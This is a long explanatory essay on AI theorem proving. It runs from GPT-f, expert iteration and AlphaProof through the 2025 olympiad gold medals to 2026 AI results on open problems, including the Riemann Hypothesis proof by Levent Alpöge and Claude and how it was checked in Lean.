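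An experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared weights and stored text more directly. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, disasters and sports results, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Their method, Synapse, uses another language model to turn the new facts into articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers, then trains the original model on them. Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54 per cent with a leading alternative.

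Synapse did especially well on questions that connected several events. But the retrained models were sometimes worse than a search of an external database at recalling exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. The researchers therefore suggest combining retraining with search.

Formal mathematics seems to need the same combination. A prover needs the exact wording of a lemma, because a small change to its conditions can make it false, and a library preserves that wording. But notes can't easily convey some kinds of judgement, such as when to give up on an approach, and these are more like the knowledge that Synapse put into the weights. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, already changes its weights while it works on a single hard problem.

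## Theorem proving as a test: from first provers to olympiad medals

AlphaProof belongs to a line of provers in which a transformer proposes steps and a proof assistant checks them. OpenAI's GPT-f was the first, in 2020. By 2025, language models were solving olympiad problems in ordinary prose, without a proof assistant.

### One proof, step by step

This contest problem comes from OpenAI's account of a prover it built for Lean in 2022. For any whole number *n* of at least 9, show that

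$$\frac{(n+2)!-(n+1)!}{n!}$$

is a perfect square. (*n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and for *n* = 9 the formula gives 100.)

Lean keeps a proof state, a list of the goals that remain and the assumptions available for each. The model reads the current goal as text and writes a tactic, a command that replaces the goal with easier ones. OpenAI's model needed three tactics:

1. The goal is to find a whole number whose square equals the formula. The model writes `use n + 1`, and the goal becomes an equation between (*n* + 1)² and the formula.
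2. The model writes `field_simp` with two lemmas as hints, which clears the fraction.
3. The model writes `ring_exp`, which multiplies out both sides and finds them equal. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

Only the first tactic requires an idea, because it has to supply a number and nothing in the goal indicates which of infinitely many to try. The other two tactics are routine algebra.

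Lean would also have accepted `use n`, because a proof may try any number, but the next goal would then have been false and no tactic could have closed it. A step that Lean accepts is therefore legal but may not lead to a proof, so a prover has to keep several alternatives open and search among them. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, that tactics may be unreliable programs. Only a small core program, the kernel, determines whether the finished proof is accepted.

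### GPT-f and the search for a proof

Polu and Sutskever (2020) introduced GPT-f in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. GPT-f writes proofs in Metamath, a language where every proof step is a substitution into a known theorem. Even proving 3 + 2 = 5 takes several steps, and the model has to supply the intermediate expression 4 + 1 itself.

For each open goal, the model wrote 32 candidate steps. The checker discarded the invalid ones, and the rest produced new goals. The software scored each goal by multiplying the probabilities the model had assigned to the steps leading to it, then worked on the goal with the highest score. For example, a goal reached by steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.1. Because every further step lowers the score, this rule favours short proofs.

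To correct for that, Polu and Sutskever trained the same model to estimate the chance that a goal can be proved. If a step leaves two goals with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the step's value is their product, 0.45, since the proof needs both.

GPT-f proved 56.22 per cent of about a thousand theorems not seen in training, compared with 21.16 per cent for the previous best system, which used recurrent networks. It had up to 32 attempts at each theorem, with 256 goals per attempt, which allows about 262,000 candidate steps. The result therefore relied heavily on search. On a similar set of theorems, the model proved 42.9 per cent with two attempts and 56.5 per cent with 32, and each doubling of the attempts added less than the one before.

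The main model had 36 layers and could read 2,048 tokens. Neither limit applied to the length of the proof. In Metamath, the current goal and the list of earlier theorems determine everything about the state, so the model never had to reread the steps that had led there. Dividing one nine-digit number by another takes about 93 steps on average, far more than the number of layers. After training with 100 examples of such proofs, and two rounds of practice, the model could complete 47 per cent of new ones. As with written reasoning, the fixed depth did not limit the number of steps. (The model still had to know the library from its weights, because the list of theorems would not have fitted in the window.)

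The Metamath community also accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs of known theorems into its main library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

### Training on its own proofs

Polu and Sutskever trained their models on about 38,000 human proofs, which is very little data for a language model. A model with 700 million parameters proved 31.6 per cent of theorems without pre-training on other text, and 42.6 per cent after pre-training on web pages, code and mathematics. Doubling its size made no further difference.

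Expert iteration was the more lasting answer to the shortage. The prover tries to prove a large set of statements, keeps every proof that the checker accepts, trains on those proofs and tries again. Statements without proofs are much easier to collect than proofs, and the checker ensures that the new training data is correct.

A prover trained this way learns nothing from statements that are far too hard for it to prove, whereas a program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. OpenAI therefore trained its 2022 prover on statements ranging from easy to hard, so that each round of proofs could bring a few more statements within reach. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2 per cent of miniF2F, a set of formal problems mostly at the level of school contests and olympiads. The previous best was 29.3 per cent. OpenAI said the prover was still "very far from best-student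 performance".

Expert iteration closely resembles Byrnes's suggested remedy, in which a person picks out glimmers of insight and trains the model on them. The selection is done by a proof checker instead of a person, and is based on correctness rather than insight. Expert iteration also changes the weights, so its success doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim that lasting progress requires new weights.

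### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof greatly extended the same loop. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

To produce the training data, DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from English into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the journal article on AlphaProof, gives a total of 80 million formal statements, so the translator presumably produced many versions of each problem. Some translations were wrong, but the essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out that this hardly matters for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove.

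A second language model served as the prover. For each statement, it suggested lines of Lean while a tree search explored several steps ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess. When Lean accepted a finished proof, training made the prover more likely to suggest the steps in that proof. DeepMind ran this loop on millions of problems over several weeks.

According to *DeepMind’s latest*, an account of the published method, the system then did well on most contest benchmarks but still struggled with the hardest problems. For those the team added test-time training:

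1. The system takes the one problem it has to solve and generates many variations of it.
2. It tries to prove or disprove the variations.
3. It updates its weights with every proof it finds.
4. It returns to the original problem with the adapted weights and repeats the cycle until it succeeds or runs out of time.

For example, a variation of a problem about two unknown numbers *a* and *b* might fix *b* at 1. What the model learns this way helps only with the problem at hand. The method is a narrow form of continual learning, and it works because Lean can check solutions to unlimited practice exercises.

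### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions under the IMO's rules.

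The systems had help and extra time that the students did not. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved one of its three problems in minutes but took up to three days for the others. Some problems also require an answer before the proof can begin. For these, the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model generated hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one every time, according to a passage from the journal article quoted in the Lean community's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025).

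The number theory problem shows what the search had to find. It asks for which positive whole numbers *a* and *b* the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. The answer is only *a* = *b* = 1, and the proof depends on looking at remainders after division by *ab* + 1:

1. For infinitely many *n*, *aⁿ* leaves the same remainder as −*b*, and *bⁿ* the same as −*a*. So *ab* + 1 divides both expressions for those *n*, and must divide the constant value that the divisor settles on.
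2. For infinitely many other *n*, both *aⁿ* and *bⁿ* leave remainder 1. So *ab* + 1 must also divide 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*.
3. A number cannot divide a smaller positive one, so *ab* ≤ *b* and *ab* ≤ *a*, which forces *a* = *b* = 1.

AlphaProof found this argument, though it proved the consequence before proving the fact that the consequence depends on. Most of the difficulty was in choosing the expression *ab* + 1. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general language model from early 2025, failed in about a dozen attempts but produced a valid informal proof when given that expression as a hint.

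The hardest problem AlphaProof solved, which only five students solved completely, concerns functions that satisfy one of two equations for every pair of inputs. A human solver first proves general facts about such functions, each of which relies on earlier ones. AlphaProof instead worked through a very long list of cases without proving any general facts. Byrnes argued that a fixed-depth network could not solve a problem requiring many dependent insights, but here a long search made most of those insights unnecessary.

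It made no progress on a problem about a snail that must cross a grid while avoiding hidden monsters. The problem needs almost no mathematical background, but DeepMind's team reportedly took more than a day to express it in Lean. The essay concluded that such systems could laboriously produce straightforward solutions but could not yet produce anything people would call creative.

### Writing the whole proof at once

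Most open provers have since dropped the step-by-step search. They generate written reasoning about the statement and then a complete Lean proof, which Lean checks as a whole. If the proof fails, the harness starts again. *LeanTree* (2025) notes that this approach benefits directly from every advance in language models, whereas tree search has improved comparatively little since its introduction.

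In a step-by-step prover, the model writes one short tactic at a time, so most of the proof's depth comes from the search. A whole-proof prover relies on the model's own chain of thought, and one early mistake can spoil the attempt. An informal proof in prose has the same weakness, and no program can alert the model to a mistake. But with prose, no one has to define concepts such as a snail's strategy in Lean first.

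The methods can be mixed. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, combined Lean's verdict as a training reward with a tree search.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a prover of the same name and compared the main open provers on miniF2F's 244 test problems and PutnamBench's 672 problems, which come from the Putnam, a hard contest for American undergraduates. A problem counts as solved if at least one of a given number of attempts passes Lean.

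| Prover | Parameters | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, best result | PutnamBench, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) | 47 (1,024 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.6% (1,024, with corrections) | 86 (184, with corrections) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048 attempts) | 93 (2,048 attempts) |

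School contests are thus nearly exhausted as a test, but 93 of 672 is only 14 per cent. Seed-Prover, a closed system from ByteDance, had solved 331 PutnamBench problems with an unknown amount of computation. The low scores of the open provers therefore reflect the limits of small models using modest amounts of computation more than the limits of transformers in general.

Model size explains little of the difference between these provers. A 4-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover solved 86.1 per cent of miniF2F in 32 attempts, more than the DeepSeek model with about 167 times as many parameters. Leang and colleagues attribute this largely to their training data. They began with about 800,000 proofs that Lean had checked, then had the model prove altered versions of the same statements and trained it on those new proofs without checking them. Lean later accepted 87.8 per cent of a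 sample of 2,000 of the unchecked proofs.

Memorisation may explain part of the models' scores on the miniF2F benchmark. When the problems were altered, Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell by 4.5 percentage points and the larger Pythagoras-Prover's by 4.8, even though Pythagoras-Prover had been trained on similar alterations. These drops suggest that the models depend partly on familiar wording, but a model that had only memorised proofs would have lost much more.

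### What the context window costs a prover

Leang and colleagues also compared fresh attempts with corrections, in which the model rereads its failed proof and tries to repair it. With a text of *m* tokens already in the window, writing *a* more tokens requires about

$$ma+\frac{a(a+1)}{2}$$

comparisons between tokens. A fresh attempt begins with a prompt of about 285 tokens and writes about 18,700, which comes to 181 million comparisons. Goedel-Prover's three rounds of writing and correcting come to about 1.06 billion, enough for nearly six fresh attempts. With roughly equal totals, Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 PutnamBench problems by starting afresh, and Goedel-Prover solved 86 by correcting.

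The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But it suggests that a record of earlier failures helps fairly little on problems of this length. If the first attempt contains an early logical error, the corrected versions often still contain it.

Room to reason matters much more. The 4-billion-parameter prover's score dropped sharply when Leang and colleagues cut the limit on its training texts from 8,192 tokens to 4,096 and the limit on its answers from 30,000 to 8,192. All of these limits are far smaller than the million-token windows of current commercial models, so the context window is unlikely to be what limits those models on contest problems.

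### Gold medals in prose

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that its experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, just enough for gold. OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, and Google waited until the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

Google's result has somewhat stronger independent support than OpenAI's, because the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's work. The account of the test conditions also comes from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, read the official problems and wrote its proofs in natural language, with "no tools or internet".

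If so, these models had almost none of AlphaProof's advantages. They had no proof checker, no hand-made translation and no extra days. Google also used Gemini directly instead of AlphaProof. General models caught up with specialised provers at this level almost at once, although *AlphaProof and the IMO* had leaned towards the specialists when it discussed the question a few months earlier.

Both companies' models failed on the sixth problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's model responded that it could not solve the problem. This response matters because a model that writes proofs in prose has no checker to reject a bad one.

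Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. With slightly different problems, the same models might have missed gold. Still, they matched very strong students, reportedly under the same conditions. They did not match the best contestant, since a perfect score requires solving the sixth problem too.

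### The bet

In early 2022, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, published forecasts about the IMO. They disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve and wanted a question that would separate their views. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gives less than 8 per cent to an AI winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent. They measured the stakes in bits of credibility:

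$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13$$

Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. The stakes were unequal because both thought gold was unlikely. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16 per cent.

AlphaProof's 2024 result fell short of gold and took too long to count under the rules. According to the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would settle the bet for 2025 on a credible public announcement, and he accepted proofs in prose. Yudkowsky won on those terms. But his forecast had been only 16 per cent, so both men had underestimated the pace of progress.

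Christiano also put 4 per cent on an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but the hardest problem that year by his definition was problem 3, which it failed to solve. In 2025 no model solved problem 6. The failures in both years were consistent with Christiano's view that ad hoc problems, which fit no standard method, would be especially hard for machines.

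### Ceilings that the contests could test

A simple version of the argument from depth fails for theorem proving. GPT-f's proofs could have several times as many steps as the model had layers, and AlphaProof solved a problem that nearly all the olympiad contestants failed to solve. Both systems wrote their proofs in pieces and searched among alternatives, so neither result shows what a single forward pass can do.

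The 2025 medals are stronger evidence against LeCun's argument about compounding errors than AlphaProof's results are, because AlphaProof had Lean to catch its mistakes. A model that writes thousands of tokens of correct argument without a checker must either make very few errors or repair most of them. LeCun's formula is still consistent with the medals if the error rate is low enough, and six problems a year are far too few for the test by length that Miranda proposed.

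These results do not contradict Lunt's forecast, since he had dismissed olympiad medals in advance. His point about length is reasonable. Contestants have about an hour and a half for each problem, and the organisers choose problems that a student can solve with school mathematics. Contestants never have to create a new definition and prove hundreds of lemmas built on it, so the medals do not test Byrnes's claim about fixed weights.

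## Theorem proving as a test: open research problems

Olympiad organisers know that a student can solve each problem in an afternoon, but open research problems come with no such guarantee. Lunt called new research the real test. Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### A counterexample in May

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model has settled a fairly famous open problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. But 288 pairs in the same grid are a knight's move apart, at a distance of √5, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 gives 288 pairs at distance one. Larger grids contain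 distances that occur even more often. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give many more unit-distance pairs than these rescaled grids, and the model found a counterexample.

A refutation of this kind needs only one construction that works, whereas a proof would have to cover every possible arrangement. OpenAI's September result on fluids was also a construction, but the August and November results on prime numbers had to cover infinitely many cases.

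### Zeros on a line

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all those other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

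The positions of the zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average spacing. Let ψ(*X*) be a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, in which each prime *p* counts as ln *p*, and counts again for each of its higher powers up to *X*. If the hypothesis is true, then for *X* of at least 74

$$|\psi(X)-X|<\frac{\sqrt{X}\,(\ln X)^2}{8\pi}$$

For *X* equal to a trillion, the count can therefore differ from *X* by at most about 30 million, or 0.003 per cent.

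In 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that the first few trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* recounts. No finite check can prove the Riemann hypothesis, so other mathematicians have tried to prove that at least a certain share of all these zeros lie on the line. By the summer of 2026, the proven minimum was 41.6 per cent. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised it to 67.2 per cent.

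Claude found this result by accident. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner's contribution was mostly messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks these helped because Claude had at first doubted that it could make any progress.

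Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) describes three and a half hours of one subagent's work. The Claude instance in charge had told it to bound the number of zeros off the line by a particular method. The subagent found that the method did not work, then used the same mathematical object for a purpose its instructions had not suggested. Getting something useful out of a failed approach is much of what Lunt meant by "deep thinking", and the model did it by writing and running programs.

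The argument represents the zeros by a large symmetric matrix. In simplified terms, zeros on the line correspond to positive eigenvalues and zeros off the line to negative ones. Claude's proof relies on an inequality between the number of such eigenvalues and two sums that mathematicians know how to estimate. A textbook inequality gives the idea. If *T* is the sum of the eigenvalues and *S* the sum of their squares, and *T* is positive, then the number *p* of positive eigenvalues satisfies

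$$p\ \ge\ \frac{T^2}{S}$$

For the eigenvalues 3, 2, 1 and −1, *T* is 5 and *S* is 15, so *p*, the number of positive eigenvalues, is at least 25/15, or about 1.67. Since *p* is a whole number, it must be at least 2 (it is actually 3). The inequality gives a minimum number of positive eigenvalues without finding any of them, so an argument of this type can give a minimum number of zeros on the line without locating them.

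Claude's subagents searched for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to check that it was new. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof and wrote a shorter version. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Claude also produced a Lean proof with another staff member. The whole search took 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price.

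Claude combined known results in a new way, joining recent work by several mathematicians to a paper from 2000. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Anthropic agreed and did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

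$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. The difficulty comes from the term (*u*·∇)*u*, in which the velocity acts on itself. The simpler equation d*u*/d*t* = *u*² shows how this can go wrong. If *u* starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time 1. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. Viscosity counteracts it, and the question is whether viscosity is always enough to prevent it.

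The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts several answers to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of its seven million-dollar Millennium problems. A solver may prove that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, or give an example of a flow that breaks down ("blows up"), with or without a smooth outside force. Guillen's *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026) describes OpenAI's result as finite-time blow-up for the three-dimensional equations with forcing. The result therefore leaves open whether a flow can blow up without an outside force. That may be why Understanding AI calls the problem solved, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* credits OpenAI with solving part of it.

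The day before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published blow-up results with smooth forcing for three related systems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They had also worked with AI. They believed they had a result for a version with weakened viscosity too, but Lean had not finished checking it. Buckmaster credited the underlying programme to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing forced blow-ups for several years.

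Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of serious misconduct. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* mentions allegations of plagiarism involving chats that the people who wrote them had considered private. These remain allegations, but they affect how much the result shows about the model's ability. If OpenAI's system started from its rivals' ideas, people had already done more of the work than the announcement suggested.

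ENTER.CO gives a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. That sum would pay 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year, so the result is much less impressive if "human level" takes cost into account. The August result used thousands of times fewer output tokens.

OpenAI's proof is not widely trusted. Hansen's team had already found that its Lean code did not match the written paper. On 2 December, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, the BBC reported that researchers still trusted OpenAI's proof less than the later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced what Understanding AI describes as a stronger solution. About two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times.

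### Seven hundred results in a day

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, all from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians now call this "The Drop". OpenAI counts 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports over 350 findings. The figure of 722 is the best count of papers. The number of separate results is probably somewhat smaller, because one result can take more than one paper, and it depends on what one considers a result.

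The model produced manuscripts for roughly 18 per cent of the about 4,000 problems it had worked on. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the share of problems the model solved may be lower.

One of the results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that the zeros all have real part exactly 1/2, while the weaker version requires only that their real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.99. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the result "a colossal shock" and says he never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. But he also found many familiar ideas in the proof, which he says people had tried but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

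That description fits Byrnes's prediction that provers would be good at recombining what is already known. It also suggests that he underestimated how much recombination could achieve. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that the model had "solved entire research programmes".

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no conventional paper. The work took about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length and reports that its timeline begins with one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October. Alpöge and Claude therefore built partly on a result that another company's model had found.

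The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for an easier setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To prove that an equation has few solutions, the method goes roughly as follows:

1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution. Let its degree be *D*.
2. Arrange for it to vanish *m* times over at each one, as (*x* − 3)² vanishes twice at 3.
3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions.

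With *D* = 1,000 and *m* = 20, there are at most 50 solutions. Mathematicians call *m* the multiplicity and can check it by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Alpöge compares looking for one to trying to differentiate whole numbers.

By Alpöge's account, he thought of combining two approaches that had worked together in a toy setting, and he guided the search to the corresponding situation for real primes. That led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of such lifts can imitate multiplicity. To count primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which means 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that there were dozens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

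IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge also admits to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. So Claude did more than fill in the details of a plan he already understood. But Alpöge was unusually well placed to make that plan. He is a number theorist with a Princeton doctorate who said after graduating from Harvard that his dream was to solve this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In August, by contrast, a non-mathematician's encouragement had produced progress on a related question but not a proof.

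The only account of how the work was divided comes from Alpöge, an employee of the company that built the model. He made his announcement the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, a coincidence he called "horrible". Any estimate of how much humans contributed depends on his account, but the correctness of the proof doesn't.

### Checking 17 million lines

The formal proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, which makes it somewhat longer than the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 24 years. At 10 to 20 tokens per line, it would fill 170 to 340 context windows of a million tokens each, but the average file has fewer than 100 lines.

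The statement at the end of all this is short. Mathlib already contained it:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if *s* is a complex number where the zeta function is zero, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then its real part is 1/2. (The function has no value at 1, but Mathlib assigns it one for convenience.)

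On 12 November, eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through the answers:

1. Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge used Mathlib's definition, which he did not write.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file. A rebuild on an isolated machine at MIT matched byte for byte.
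3. Does it prove exactly that statement? A separate comparison tool confirmed that it does.
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero".

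For comparison, in 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees would say only that they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then formalised the proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. Some proofs were therefore too long for human referees well before language models began to write them, and formal checking is now fast enough to verify proofs as models produce them.

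The certification covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... The library does not cover wider families of functions.

As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize (The Week, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so an award before the end of 2028 is very unlikely.

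### An unfinished proof by hand

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo and his former adviser, Brian Conrad, had planned another year of work. Conrad said that if they kept silent, people would conclude that human creativity needs AI.

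Masullo was trying to prove a more general theorem than Alpöge's, for a family of functions that includes the Dirichlet ones. But the draft is not yet a proof. On page 522, he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the positions of the zeros. Within about eight hours, readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy works.

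If the strategy works, a single person was close to proving the hypothesis, and AI would have surpassed the best individual in speed but not in depth. So far, no one has proved what Alpöge and Claude proved without AI.

### What forecasters expected

Hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026. Tao had speculated in October that people and AI together might find one by 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of its forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. When asked, Claude put the chance of such an attempt succeeding within 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

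On the scale Christiano and Yudkowsky used for their bet, the superforecasters lost log₂(1/0.10), or 3.3 bits, and Claude lost 11. Christiano had lost at least 3.6 bits on his forecast about olympiad gold. People who study AI closely have thus underestimated its progress in mathematics twice in two years, by similar amounts.

Some forecasters then became more optimistic. Within days, the price in one prediction market implied a more than 50 per cent chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5 per cent a week earlier. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, called that an overreaction.

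### Successes and the problems behind them

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds, because companies rarely announce failures. Tao and his interviewer discussed this selection bias in March, in Patel's *Terence Tao*. The October release is the most useful guide because it reports how many problems the model attempted. The model failed to produce a manuscript for about 3,300 of the 4,000. Even the 18 per cent for which it produced one may overstate its ability, if the people who compiled the list favoured problems that looked suitable.

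But almost no mathematician could solve 18 per cent of a list of 4,000 open problems from many fields. Most could not even understand the problem statements outside their own speciality. A high failure rate is normal in research, so it is a weak argument that transformers cannot reach human level.

Selection also cannot explain the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because that was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, contrasts it with the earlier results, which one could reasonably suspect of being famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. However, Claude had failed at the Riemann Hypothesis in August, and an expert guided the version that succeeded in November, so the proof doesn't mean that such a system can solve any problem on request.

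Lunt's forecast that AI would produce no important breakthroughs by the end of 2027, "except by accident", now looks wrong. The August result could perhaps count as an accident, but a six-week pursuit of the best-known problem in mathematics can't.

### Whether anyone understands the results

Many mathematicians object that solving problems was never the main purpose of their work. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that mathematics exists to produce understanding, and that its usefulness can't be separated from that understanding. Someone who lacks a crucial piece of understanding doesn't know what to ask for, so a machine that answers questions is less useful than it seems if people lose the understanding they need to ask good ones.

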